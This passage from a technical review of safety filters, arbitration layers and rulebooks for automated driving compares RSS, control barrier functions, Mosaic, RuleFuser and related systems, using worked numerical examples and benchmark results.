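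When the overview appeared, the working group knew of only two such assumptions in regulation. German rules allowed a car to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², which would lengthen the 22.8 m gap to 25.3 m. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping classed any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

IEEE 2846 therefore requires developers to state their assumptions, but not to use the same values. This lets an auditor at least ask where a value came from. IEEE states that errors in perception and prediction are outside the standard's scope, and that compliance does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

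### How safety filters look ahead

The RSS formula shows when the car is too close, while a safety filter changes the command. The filter can supervise a controller of any design (*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, 2026). The main types of filter differ in how far ahead they look.

A control barrier function is a number h that stays at or above zero while the car is safe, such as the gap to the car ahead minus a required clearance. The filter limits how quickly h may fall. In a common version, h must keep at least a fraction 1 − λ of its value at each step, where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, a margin of 10 m may shrink to no less than 8 m after one step and 6.4 m after two.

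*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) explains that the filter can start braking too late. For example, a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 50 km/h, with a filter that runs ten times a second, covers 1.39 m per step. With λ = 0.2, the condition allows the car to continue at full speed until the margin is 6.9 m. But with brakes that deliver 6 m/s², the car needs 16 m to stop, so it can no longer stop in time when the filter first requires braking.

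Reachability analysis avoids this by working out which states the car and other road users can reach. The most thorough version finds every state from which the car can still avoid a crash, so it intervenes only when it has to. But the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables, so this version can't be used for scenes with many cars.

A predictive safety filter plans a sequence of commands that ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. It passes on a command only if such a sequence would still be available afterwards.

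Xu and colleagues compared two kinds of safety filter in simulations of a roundabout and an intersection. They used ten learned policies that they had deliberately left unsafe. Without a filter, these policies collided 1.39 times per kilometre. Five filters that checked only one step ahead reduced this to between 0.25 and 1.22. Every remaining collision followed a step at which the filter found no command that met its conditions. With the six filters that checked whether the cars could still brake to a stop, there were no collisions.

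### The neuro-symbolic safety guard

The usual correction method is projection. The filter computes the set of allowed commands and replaces any proposed command outside it with the nearest one inside. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, August 2026) gives a full example, in which the researchers attached a guard to TransFuser v6, an end-to-end driving model, without retraining the model. "Neuro-symbolic" means that a neural network proposes a command and explicit rules then restrict it.

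The guard represents a command as two numbers, each between −1 and 1. The first, u, is throttle minus brake, so 1 is full throttle and −1 is full braking. The second, s, is steering. At each time step, the guard goes through three stages.

In the read stage, it collects information the driving model already produces or receives: detected objects, an overhead map of the scene, radar measurements and the model's planned path.

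In the reason stage, each of five rules produces one limit. Four rules cap u to account for obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights and pedestrians. The fifth caps steering more tightly as speed rises, so that the car does not lose grip.

For the red-light rule, for example, the guard first calculates the highest speed from which the car can still stop before the line, √(2 × braking rate × distance). If the line is 20 m away and the assumed braking rate is 4 m/s², that speed is 12.6 m/s. A car at 50 km/h is 1.2 m/s too fast. The guard divides this excess by a scaling constant to get the cap on u. If the constant were 5 m/s, the cap would be about −0.25, or a quarter of full braking. The actual rule also weakens the cap when the model's confidence that the light is red is low.

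The obstacle rule applies an RSS-type stopping distance only to objects in a corridor around the planned path. Checking a simple box in front of the car instead would make it brake for parked cars at every bend. The rule also has a radar channel that responds to any solid object, even if the camera software cannot classify it. If the planned path clearly leads around an obstacle, the corridor narrows so that the rule does not block the manoeuvre.

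In the restrict stage, the guard combines the limits into a set of allowed commands:

C = {x : Dx ≤ g}

Here x is the pair (u, s), g is the list of limits, and D is a fixed table that records which limit applies to which of the two numbers. The guard then picks the command in C with the smallest squared distance from the model's proposal.

Each rule limits either u or s, never a combination, so the nearest allowed command can be found by trimming each number separately. When several rules cap the same number, the lowest cap applies. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues write that "the most restrictive admissible bound wins". For example, if the model proposes u = 0.4 and s = 0.1, and the rules cap u at 0.1, −0.25 and 0.6, the car gets u = −0.25 and s = 0.1.

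The "most restrictive wins" policy works because all four rules limit u in the same direction. None can require more than full braking, so full braking always satisfies all of them. RSS depends on the same property. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate a separate limit on acceleration for each nearby car and apply the lowest. They point out that a rule requiring a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind would break this method, because it could conflict with the rule to brake for the car ahead. The policy therefore avoids conflicts by leaving out any rule that might require acceleration or a swerve.

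Trimming the two numbers separately has a drawback in the van example. The model proposes steering around the pedestrian without braking. The pedestrian rule could then require hard braking, while the steering cap leaves the swerve unchanged. The car would slow down as it crossed into the oncoming lane and spend longer there than the model had planned. The model would recompute its path within a fraction of a second, but from a position and speed that were not in its original plan.

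One alternative is to slow the car without changing its intended path. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, using simulated robot arms working near a moving object. The learned policy completed 69% of its tasks when the arm braked along its path, but 4% when a control barrier function pushed the arm aside into positions unlike those in the policy's training data. However, a car halfway through overtaking can't just wait, as a robot arm usually can.

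### What the guard achieved in simulation

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard on Fail2Drive, a benchmark of 200 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. The routes come in 100 pairs. Both routes in a pair have the same hazard on the same road, but one uses familiar objects and layouts and the other uses unfamiliar ones. The success rate is the share of routes the car completes cleanly, and the driving score measures progress, with deductions for infractions.

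| Test | Measure | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar routes | Success rate | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Unfamiliar routes | Driving score | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Familiar routes | Success rate | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Familiar routes | Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 |

The paper's headline improvement of 15% is relative and corresponds to 10.6 percentage points. The share of routes with a collision fell from 6.3% to 3.0% for pedestrians, from 15.0% to 7.7% for static obstacles, and from 4.7% to 3.3% for vehicles. But the car drove too slowly on 92.0% of routes, up from 72.3%, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points.

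These are good results for an add-on that needs no training. Halving pedestrian collisions matters far more than a few late arrivals, and the researchers rightly object that a stalled car gets much the same driving score as a crashed one. But the results without the add-on come from a public leaderboard, while those with it come from the researchers' own runs, so small differences may mean little.

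Results on familiar routes suggest a bigger drawback than the paper's emphasis implies. On Bench2Drive, a second benchmark with situations the model knows well, the success rate fell from 99.0% to 94.8%, so more than five times as many routes failed. Most everyday driving is familiar, so a robotaxi company would notice the extra failures quickly, even if nearly all of them were harmless stops.

### When no command satisfies every limit

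The guard can always brake fully, but that may not solve the problem. In one test, the model planned a path into the oncoming lane. The guard could not allow any movement along it, so it kept the car stopped until the route timed out. Like a selector, the guard cannot produce a safe trajectory that the planner never proposed.

Other filters can reach a point where no available command satisfies their limits. This may happen because the limits apply to combinations of speed and steering, or because a hard limit on the margin requires more braking than the car has. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) notes that in practice the problem often results from sensor noise or from movements that the filter's model of the machine leaves out.

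One common remedy is slack, which lets the filter exceed a limit at a numerical penalty heavy enough that it does so only when it has no alternative. The one-step filters that Xu and colleagues tested needed slack in 18 to 59% of steps. Slack keeps the software running, but the guarantee no longer holds. The size of each penalty also determines which limit the filter exceeds first, so a developer who sets the penalties is ranking the rules, perhaps without meaning to.

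Another remedy is an emergency stop, which is simple but may itself end in a collision. Xu and colleagues instead use a filter that accepts a command only if every car could afterwards brake to a standstill along its route without touching another car or the edge of the lane. The filter can therefore always fall back on a braking manoeuvre that it checked at the previous step. In their tests, it had to use full braking 3.3 times per 1,000 decisions, compared with 65.7 times for a simpler filter that either accepted a command or replaced it with braking.

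The proof holds only if the cars start in a state from which they can still avoid a collision, and if this remains true when anyone or anything new arrives. The pedestrian in the van example breaks the second condition, so the guarantee does not cover that case. Xu and colleagues also assume that every car cooperates and shares its position and route by radio without delay. These assumptions could hold for a fleet in a depot or port, but not on today's public roads.

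### What is a guarantee worth when its inputs are wrong?

All these proofs show that there will be no collision if their assumptions hold. They therefore remain valid when the perception software misses a pedestrian, but they no longer rule out a collision. The guard on TransFuser v6 is vulnerable to such errors because it gets most of its information from the model it is supposed to correct. Its radar channel helps. In one test, the model mistook a painted wall for open road and accelerated, and the guard intervened because the radar had detected something solid. The guard would not protect a pedestrian whom neither the cameras nor the radar detected.

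Measurement errors matter even when the car has detected everything. If the front car in the RSS example is doing 40 km/h but the software thinks it is doing 50, the software calculates a safe gap of 22.8 m when the car needs 27.2 m. Römer and colleagues include such errors in their proof by assuming they stay below a known limit. Koopman and colleagues doubt that a car's software can ever be certain of this, because a run of unusually bad measurements is always possible, however unlikely. In their view, setting a "worst case" that is only probably the worst hides the problem.

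The most practical reply from defenders of formal rules is that the margins are deliberately generous. *ScenePilot* (2026), a paper on generating dangerous test scenarios, describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative and says this is desirable in a deployed car. The Porsche example supports this, because the rear car avoided a crash even though the assumption about the front car was wrong by more than half.

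Hasuo defends RSS on different grounds. Accidents can still happen under RSS because other drivers may break its rules, but it makes the expected behaviour explicit, so that after a crash investigators can work out who departed from it. A purely learned driver offers nothing comparable. This helps courts and engineers, though not the person who was hit, and a company that sells the technology has an obvious interest in a definition of blame that its cars can satisfy.

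Koopman and colleagues raised many of the objections but still want to keep the proofs. They propose dividing the conditions a car may meet into many small regions, such as flat dry road or a hill with patches of ice, each with its own braking limits and its own proof. The uncertainty is then whether the car has picked the right region, and it can estimate this from temperature, weather reports, maps and occasional tests of its own brakes.

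This seems the most promising of the replies because it specifies what engineers should measure. The required gap depends heavily on that measurement. In their calculation for 90 km/h, a car that can reliably brake at 0.6 g (about 5.9 m/s²) needs a gap of 27 m behind a car that brakes at up to 0.7 g. If its own tyres are on a slippery patch that allows only 0.1 g, it needs 325 m.

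## How does the arbitration layer choose a trajectory?

The neuro-symbolic guard can only adjust the command from its one learned driver. An arbitration layer that receives several complete trajectories has to compare them, and it needs a fallback for when none is acceptable.

### One decision in Mosaic

Mosaic, the framework by Le Large and colleagues, combines a rule-based planner with a learned one. The rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, follows a lane. It tries five target speeds at each of three positions, the middle of the lane and 1 m to either side, and proposes the best of the 15 trajectories. The learned planner, FlowDrive, uses a neural network trained on recorded driving, with some hand-written post-processing. It also varies its trajectories slightly to find manoeuvres such as overtaking.

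At each step, the two planners each propose a trajectory. A shared verifier then checks both over the next two seconds, assuming all other road users keep their present speed and direction. It rejects a trajectory if it predicts a collision that would be the car's fault. Mosaic scores the trajectories that pass and carries out the one with the higher score. If neither passes, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s².

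In the van example, PDM-Closed would fail the check, provided the verifier counts hitting the pedestrian as the car's fault. PDM-Closed can move the car only 1 m sideways, and the car needs 2 m to clear the pedestrian. Even with emergency braking, the car would reach the pedestrian after 1.9 s. If FlowDrive proposes the swerve, the swerve passes because the oncoming car is still 61 m away when the two-second forecast ends. Mosaic then carries it out, since it is the only proposal left. If FlowDrive does not propose a swerve, the car makes an emergency stop and hits the pedestrian at 34 km/h.

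The solid line has almost no effect on which trajectory is chosen. The verifier checks only for collisions, and although the scoring penalises driving against the traffic, a low score cannot stop a trajectory that is the only one available. The designers have ranked lane markings below collisions by leaving them out of the veto.

### The scoring formula

The score is a product of five numbers, each between 0 and 1:

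S = C × A × D × G × P

- C is the collision score, which falls as the predicted overlap between the car and another object grows.
- A is the share of the trajectory's positions that lie inside the drivable area.
- D is 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on how far the car drives against the traffic.
- G penalises standing still. It is the car's progress as a share of the progress expected at its current speed, divided by 0.2 and capped at 1.
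- P is a weighted average of performance: (5 × progress + 7 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 14.

Because the formula multiplies C, A and D, a zero in any of them makes the total 0. Suppose a lorry blocks the lane. One trajectory overtakes it smoothly but drives a long way against the traffic, so D is 0, everything else is 1, and the total is 0. The other trajectory creeps along behind the lorry at 5% of the expected progress. Its G is 0.25, its P is 0.66, and its total is about 0.17, so it wins. If Mosaic averaged the five numbers instead, the overtaking trajectory would win by 0.80 to 0.78, because its other scores would make up for driving against the traffic.

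The gate closes completely only when a factor reaches zero. C rarely reaches zero for a pedestrian, because the formula measures the overlap as a share of the car's own area. If a car covers about 10 m² and a pedestrian about 0.5 m², C cannot fall below 0.95, so a trajectory that would run someone over in three seconds loses little of its score.

The verifier compensates for this once the collision is less than two seconds away. Two seconds is enough warning to stop from 80 km/h on a dry road. On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², with the same 0.3 s delay, a car travelling faster than 49 km/h cannot stop in time.

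The average test score depends little on the exact weights in P. When Le Large and colleagues halved or doubled the weights for progress and time to collision, the score changed by at most 0.33 points out of 100.

The tie rule decided which planner drove in 52.6% of steps. In these steps the two proposals had equal scores, and the designers gave all ties to the learned planner. The rule-based planner won outright in 28.8% of steps and the learned planner in 18.6%. The learned planner therefore drove about 71% of the time, although it lost most of the steps that weren't tied.

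### What the verifier and the second planner contribute

Le Large and colleagues tested Mosaic on 1,118 scenarios from nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded city driving. They used closed-loop simulation, in which the car's decisions change what happens next. In the runs below, the surrounding cars also responded to the self-driving car.

| Configuration | At-fault collisions | Scenarios scoring zero | Average score |
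|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, original | 25 | 35 | 92.18 |
| FlowDrive, original | 25 | 32 | 92.96 |
| Both planners, no verifier | 40 | 38 | 92.82 |
| PDM-Closed with Mosaic's verifier | 17 | 28 | 92.37 |
| FlowDrive with Mosaic's verifier | 15 | 23 | 93.37 |
| Full Mosaic | 16 | 17 | 94.18 |

The reduction in collisions comes from the verifier. With it, each planner alone did about as well as the two together. The planners' original safety checks worked only below 18 km/h and braked at about 4 m/s², while Mosaic's verifier works at all speeds and its emergency stop brakes twice as hard. The researchers changed the checks and the braking at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

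The second planner improved the car's driving, raising the average score and reducing the number of scenarios that scored zero. When one proposal failed verification, the other passed about five times out of six.

Even so, the planners' failures are far from independent. PDM-Closed failed verification in 0.45% of steps and FlowDrive in 0.37%. If these failures were independent, both planners would fail together in about 3 of the 166,806 steps. They failed together in 197 (0.12%), about 70 times as many. A car that suddenly turns across the road is a problem for both planners, and the verifier judges both planners' trajectories against the same forecast.

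The gain from combining planners was larger on interPlan, a set of 80 harder scenarios. Mosaic scored 54.10, compared with 44.05 for FlowDrive, the better of its two planners. On roads blocked by crashed cars, each planner scored zero alone, while Mosaic scored 29.80. But there are only ten such scenarios, so success in three or four of them could account for the result. In construction zones, where both planners scored about 18, Mosaic did no better.

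### Who decides what "at fault" means?

The collision counts leave out crashes that are classed as someone else's fault. nuPlan uses a simple geometric rule, set in advance, to assign fault for each kind of crash.

Le Large and colleagues inspected the 16 remaining at-fault collisions. Five scenarios started in a collision or just before an unavoidable one, and five involved false or unstable detections that nuPlan treats as real objects. Four resulted from the verifier's simple forecast and from perception noise. The researchers judged that the last two were wrongly classed as the car's fault, because the other vehicle had caused them. They may well be right, but they inspected only crashes classed as the car's fault, so they could not find any that had been wrongly left out of that group.

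The verifier makes the same judgement while the car is driving. It lets through a trajectory that ends in a collision if someone else would be at fault. Without this rule, a tailgating driver could stop the car from braking. However, the rule also means the verifier will not make the car avoid a crash that the car could prevent but would not be blamed for.

### What to do after a rejection

When both proposals fail, Mosaic moves directly to an emergency stop. The verifier never checks this stop, because if it could fail a check, the car might have no command to follow. But an unchecked stop isn't always safe. Stopping suddenly in traffic is dangerous, and Mosaic's stop follows a straight line, so a car stopping from 50 km/h on a bend with a radius of 60 m would end up about 1.2 m outside its intended path.

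*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Spieker, Le Large and Lauer, 2024) describes a more gradual approach that uses arbitration graphs, the structure on which Mosaic is based. Each manoeuvre, such as following a lane or changing lanes, has its own conditions for starting and continuing. An arbitrator sorts the available manoeuvres by preference and carries out the first one that passes verification. Every manoeuvre must also have a fail-safe trajectory that avoids everywhere other road users could reach.

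If no manoeuvre passes, the car continues its last trajectory, provided that is still safe. If not, it follows the fail-safe trajectory, with an unverified emergency stop as the last resort.

To test this, Spieker and colleagues deliberately made the lane-change manoeuvre too optimistic. Without verification, the simulated car moved into the path of a faster one and collided with it at 5.3 s. With verification, it slowed down in its own lane until the other car had passed. The test shows that the mechanism works in a scenario designed to need it. The intermediate fallbacks are useful when a planner fails for a moment, but they would do little in the van example. The car planned both its last trajectory and the fail-safe one before the pedestrian appeared, so both may lead through the spot where the pedestrian now stands.

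When *SafetyNet*, the 2021 system with a rule-based fallback layer, rejects a trajectory, it generates alternatives that follow the lane at various speeds or stop, discards those that fail its checks, and takes the one closest to the rejected trajectory. This keeps the disruption small, but closeness to a bad trajectory is an odd measure of quality, and Mosaic's separate score seems better.

SafetyNet reduced collisions by 95%, from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 simulated miles. That is still one collision every 217 miles, although the count includes coming within 5 cm of a road edge. On more than 150 miles of San Francisco streets, with safety drivers on board, the fallback layer regularly took over and was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time.

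A car that avoids a collision may then get stuck. *AutoAgent0* (2026) measures this on Fail2Drive, the benchmark of short routes that the guard's developers also used. A rule-based verifier with a cautious fallback cut a learned driver's collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but the success rate fell from 63.4% to 60.0%. Better object detection then raised the success rate to 74.0% and lowered collisions to 0.050 per route.

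The system's last component is a recovery planner. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, picks a manoeuvre such as creeping forward, going around the obstacle or reversing. If the resulting trajectory fails the verifier's checks, the model uses the reasons to revise its choice. Adding this planner raised the success rate to 83.4%, but collisions also rose, to 0.145 per route, because driving past an obstacle is riskier than waiting behind it. The choice of manoeuvre matters, since picking one at random gave a success rate of 73.0% and 0.210 collisions per route, both worse than with the cautious fallback.

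The researchers also adapted six other safety layers to the same driver, including one based on RSS. All six completed fewer routes than the driver did alone, though the comparison may be somewhat unfair because the researchers used their own versions of these competing methods. Recovery in *AutoAgent0* takes seconds per decision, so it suits a blocked road but is far too slow for the pedestrian behind the van.

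### Relying on the rules in unfamiliar places

Mosaic compares its planners the same way in every scene, whereas *RuleFuser* (Patrikar, Veer and colleagues, 2024) gives the learned planner more influence in familiar scenes. Its rule-based and learned planners assess the same list of candidate trajectories. The rule-based planner distributes a fixed number of votes among them, using seven rules ranked by importance. The learned planner adds its own votes, with more to distribute when the scene resembles its training data. RuleFuser then chooses the trajectory with the most votes.

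Suppose the rules give 90 votes to braking and 10 to a swerve. In a familiar scene, the learned planner might have 400 votes and give 80 to braking and 320 to the swerve. The swerve then wins by 330 to 170. In an unfamiliar scene, the planner might have only 20 votes. If it divides them in the same proportion, braking wins by 94 to 26.

Patrikar and colleagues trained the learned planner in Boston and tested it combined with the rules in Singapore, then did the reverse. On their measure of unsafe plans, the combination scored 58% lower than the learned planner alone in Singapore and 19% lower in Boston, an average reduction of 38.43%. In Singapore, nearly all of the reduction came from the rules. The learned planner scored 0.55 (lower is safer), the rules alone 0.25, and the combination 0.23.

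In Boston, the rules alone were no safer than the learned planner from Singapore, but the combination was safer than either. The rule-based planner did badly because it assumed that other cars would keep a constant speed. Mosaic's verifier makes the same assumption.

The measure of familiarity works less well than the idea behind it suggests. The planner trained in Singapore had only about 20% fewer votes in Boston, even though traffic there is denser and drives on the other side of the road. The test compared three-second plans with recordings instead of letting the system drive, so it doesn't show how errors would accumulate.

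### Why averaging two plans is dangerous

RuleFuser combines votes and then picks a single trajectory. A system can also average the planners' commands, which is riskier. If one planner would steer left around a box in the road and the other would steer right, both plans are safe, but averaging them would send the car into the box.

Averaging can also lead to a worse outcome. In the van example, a car that averaged the emergency stop and the swerve would brake at 4 m/s² and steer half as hard as in the swerve. It would move only about 1.3 m sideways before reaching the pedestrian, and it needs 2 m to miss them. It would hit them at 61 km/h, much faster than if it had only braked.

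Elgouhary and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Robust Global–Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors*, average the commands of two hand-written controllers in a simulated race car. One controller follows the racing line and the other steers towards open space that the lidar detects. A small network, trained by reinforcement learning, outputs a number α between 0 and 1. The car's steering and speed command is then:

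u = (1 − α) × u(line) + α × u(gap)

Learning is limited to this one number, so engineers can still inspect both controllers. With the learned gate, the car overtook its opponent in all ten heats on a track it had not trained on. A controller that chose among simulated paths did nearly as well, overtaking in nine heats and running out of time in the other. The learned gate also coped better when the researchers added noise, delays and false readings to the lidar data.

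The design includes a stop command for when the car gets too close to something or its data are out of date. This would limit the damage from a bad average, but the experiment does not include a case in which the two controllers steer toward opposite sides of an obstacle.

### When to switch, and when to switch back

Choosing one planner at a time avoids the bad trajectories that averaging can produce, but the car may switch planners too often. If it switches whenever a confidence value crosses 0.5, a value that wavers between 0.49 and 0.51 could make it switch several times a second. It might then begin a swerve, abandon it and begin again, which is worse than either staying in lane or completing the swerve.

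Mosaic chooses again at every step, which seems to lower its score slightly in some scenarios. In 4 of the 14 nuPlan scenario types, it scored up to 2.4 points less than the better planner alone. Le Large and colleagues attribute this to occasional switches to the weaker planner.

One remedy is to keep an active manoeuvre going for as long as its conditions hold, as arbitration graphs do. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel instead smooth α, moving it only part of the way to its new value at each step. This delays its response to sudden changes. If α moves a fifth of the remaining distance at each step, 30 times a second, it takes 11 steps, or 0.37 s, to complete 90% of a sudden change. A car at 80 km/h covers about 8 m in that time.

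The timing of the first switch is just as important. *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework* (Aksjonov and Kyrki, 2022) describes an early system for turning left across oncoming traffic. A learned controller operates the throttle, and a rule-based controller takes over when the car is just far enough from the crossing point to stop before it. The required distance is v²/2a, where v is speed and a is braking rate. At 25 km/h and 5 m/s², this is 4.8 m. The formula allows no time for the brakes to respond, and a delay of 0.3 s would add 2.1 m. As in Simplex, the switch must come while the fallback can still work, but if it comes very early, the rule-based controller does most of the driving.

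Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, also define when the learned policy should get control back. Their method divides situations according to what the original policy would do next. In feasible states, the policy will stay safe if left alone. In recoverable states, it would eventually crash, but a correction can still bring the car back to a feasible state. The car's output is:

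original policy + g × correction

In feasible states, g is 0 and the policy drives as before. In recoverable states, g is 1 and a trained network adds a correction to the planned trajectory. Two other networks estimate whether a state is feasible and how easily the car can recover from it, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The correction starts when the feasibility estimate falls below 0.3, provided the recovery estimate is at least 0.1. It ends only when the feasibility estimate rises above 0.9, and the gap between the two thresholds prevents the correction from switching rapidly on and off.

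In one simulated case, the car approaches a red light while another vehicle moves into its path from the side. Under the original policy, the car slows down and is hit. The edited policy intervenes three times, for 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 s, and the car speeds up slightly and gets past with 0.53 m to spare. Without either of the first two interventions, the car crashes.

A guard that can only brake would never find this solution. However, the method counts only collisions and leaving the drivable area as unsafe, so a car that speeds up towards a red light needs another check to make sure it stops there.

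Guan and Li tested the method on 1,708 nuPlan scenarios, of which the original policy failed 244. The edited policy fixed 117 of these failures (48%) but caused 13 new ones, so the total fell by 43%, to 140. Retraining the whole policy on the same dangerous scenarios fixed almost as many failures but caused 593 new ones. This is strong evidence for changing a good policy only where it fails.

The paper also proves that the car stays safe as long as every disturbance leaves it in a feasible or recoverable state. The proof assumes that the system knows exactly which states these are. The networks only estimate which states qualify, using simulated runs of limited length, so the guarantee does not apply to the system the researchers tested.

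### What simulation scores leave out

Mosaic's scoring formula imitates nuPlan's evaluation, with smoother scales, so a high nuPlan score partly reflects that Mosaic chooses trajectories by criteria similar to those it is tested on. This is less of a problem for the collision counts, but they are small, and Le Large and colleagues treat the difference between 15, 16 and 17 collisions as noise. At nuPlan's time step of a tenth of a second, the whole test amounts to about 4.6 hours of driving, which a hundred robotaxis would cover in under three minutes.

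A score of 94 also does not mean that Mosaic drives better than a person. Replaying the human drivers' recorded trajectories scores 80.32 on the same test and only 14.76 on interPlan, but a replay cannot react when the simulated traffic departs from the original, whereas a human driver would.

Simulated traffic is also simpler than real traffic. In the reactive version of nuPlan, the simulated drivers follow a basic car-following model, so they do not panic, wave the self-driving car through or misread its intentions. Perception is easier to study in simulation, because researchers can replace the car's estimates with the true values. *AutoAgent0* did this and the success rate rose from 83.4% to 90.3%, so perception errors explain a good part of the remaining failures.

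Of these systems, only *SafetyNet* drove on public roads in its experiments. It covered 150 miles, which is too short a distance to measure a collision rate. A car that crashed once every 217 miles, as SafetyNet did in simulation, would have an even chance of driving that far without a collision.

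## What happens when the safety rules conflict with each other?

Any system of absolute rules needs a default like Mosaic's unchecked emergency stop, because such rules only pass or fail each movement. In the van example with the oncoming car 100 m away, every movement fails because every movement ends in a collision. The rules then don't distinguish between hitting the pedestrian at 34 km/h and at 80 km/h.

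### Measuring violations instead of forbidding them

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method they used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. The method still works when the car cannot obey every rule. Each rule returns a number, which is zero if the car complies and grows with the severity of the violation. For a speed limit, the number could be the time the car spends above the limit multiplied by its largest excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that braking still lowers the number when the car cannot avoid a collision.

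Someone then has to decide how to combine the numbers. A weighted sum multiplies each violation by a weight and adds the results. A lexicographic order compares two trajectories on the top-ranked rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. A rulebook also ranks the rules, but it may leave some pairs unranked.

### The van example with numbers

Suppose the oncoming car is 150 m away, and the car can either brake in its lane or swerve across the solid line. Three rules apply:

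- The pedestrian rule returns the square of the speed at which the car hits a pedestrian. Braking scores 88.5 and swerving scores 0.
- The vehicle rule returns the square of the closing speed in a collision with another vehicle. Braking scores 0. A head-on collision at 44.4 m/s scores 1,975.
- The line rule returns the number of seconds the car spends across the line. Braking scores 0 and swerving scores about 2.

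The swerve succeeds only narrowly, so it could also end in a head-on collision. If the probability of that is p, the swerve's expected score on the vehicle rule is 1,975p.

Suppose a weighted sum gives both collision rules a weight of 1 and the line rule a weight of 10. The sum is then 88.5 for braking and 20 + 1,975p for swerving, so the car swerves if p, the risk of a head-on collision, is below about 3.5%. If the developer raises the weight of the line rule to 50, the sum for swerving is at least 100, and the car hits the pedestrian even when the other lane is certain to stay clear. If the developer instead raises the weight of the pedestrian rule to 5, because a pedestrian has no airbag, the car swerves until p reaches about 21%. A developer could defend a pedestrian weight of either 1 or 5, but with a weight of 5 the car swerves at up to about six times the risk of a head-on collision.

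The table compares these weighted sums with several rankings, from the most important rule to the least.

| Method | p = 0 | p = 1% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, line weight 10 | Swerve | Swerve | Brake |
| Weighted sum, line weight 50 | Brake | Brake | Brake |
| Line, then both collision rules | Brake | Brake | Brake |
| Pedestrian, vehicle, line | Swerve | Swerve | Swerve |
| Vehicle, pedestrian, line | Swerve | Brake | Brake |
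| Collisions merged into one rule, then line | Swerve | Swerve | Brake |
| Rulebook: pedestrian and vehicle unranked, both above line | Swerve | No answer | No answer |

A strict order stops the car from accepting a collision for the sake of comfort or lane discipline, but it also lets the smallest gain on the top rule outweigh any loss on the rules below it. If the pedestrian rule is on top, the car swerves even if a head-on collision is certain. It would also accept that collision to reduce the speed at which it hits the pedestrian from 34 to 33 km/h. If the vehicle rule is on top, the car brakes and hits the pedestrian to avoid even a one-in-a-million chance of a head-on collision.

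Merging the two collision rules avoids both extremes, and the car then swerves if p is below 4.5%. But the merged rule implicitly gives equal weight to a pedestrian and to people in a car with airbags, since it counts a given squared speed as equally bad for both. The developer still has to choose that weight, even though it no longer appears in the ranking.

### How a rulebook compares two trajectories

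Formally, a rulebook is a finite set of rules R with a pre-order, which is a ranking that may place two rules equal or leave them unranked relative to each other. The ranking must be transitive, so if rule A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. Each rule r assigns a number r(x) ≥ 0 to every possible outcome x. An outcome includes the movements of the car and all other road users.

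Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if the following holds for every rule r on which x does worse:

if r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x does worse, x does better on a more important rule. It is strictly better if y is not also at least as good as x. Censi and colleagues prove that this comparison is transitive, so it can never rank A above B, B above C and C above A. If the rulebook ranks every rule above or below every other, the comparison is the same as a lexicographic order.

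Suppose the rulebook puts both collision rules above the line rule but does not rank them against each other. If p is zero, the swerve does worse than braking only on the line rule, and its advantage on the higher pedestrian rule makes up for that. If p is above zero, the swerve also does worse on the vehicle rule, while braking still does worse on the pedestrian rule. No higher rule compensates for either disadvantage, so neither movement is at least as good as the other, and the rulebook does not determine which to choose. Ranking the two collision rules as equal would not help unless someone also merged them with a formula.

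Leaving some rules unranked can be useful for less serious choices. Censi and colleagues give the example of a car that can stop behind an obstacle, squeeze past it within the lane, or cross the lane boundary and pass with more room. Their rulebook ranks getting past the obstacle highest but leaves lane keeping and clearance unranked against each other. The car should therefore pass rather than stop, and the manufacturer decides how by ranking lane keeping higher, so that the car squeezes past, or clearance higher, so that it crosses the boundary.

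Ranking two previously unranked rules never reverses a strict preference the rulebook already contained. A regulator could therefore set a few priorities and let companies add the rest. However, new rules are safe to add only below all the others. A new traffic law that belongs in the middle could overturn comparisons engineers have already tested.

### Ranking by fault

A developer can also split the collision rule by fault. Censi and colleagues rank avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding those that another road user would cause, which they say captures the idea of RSS. They tested this on the planner of a research car travelling at 9.5 m/s. The planner received false information that two vehicles had appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, and were approaching slowly. With braking limited to 3.5 m/s², the car could not avoid a collision.

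When all collisions counted equally, the planner made the car swerve and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When avoiding at-fault collisions took priority, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way. The drawback of the fault ranking is that it led to a faster impact, and people in either vehicle might reasonably object to that.

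In the van example, this ranking would probably favour braking, because a head-on collision in the opposite lane would be the automated car's fault, while hitting a pedestrian who stepped out from behind the van might not be. If it were not, any chance of a head-on collision would outweigh the certainty of hitting the pedestrian.

### Adding a threshold for acceptable risk

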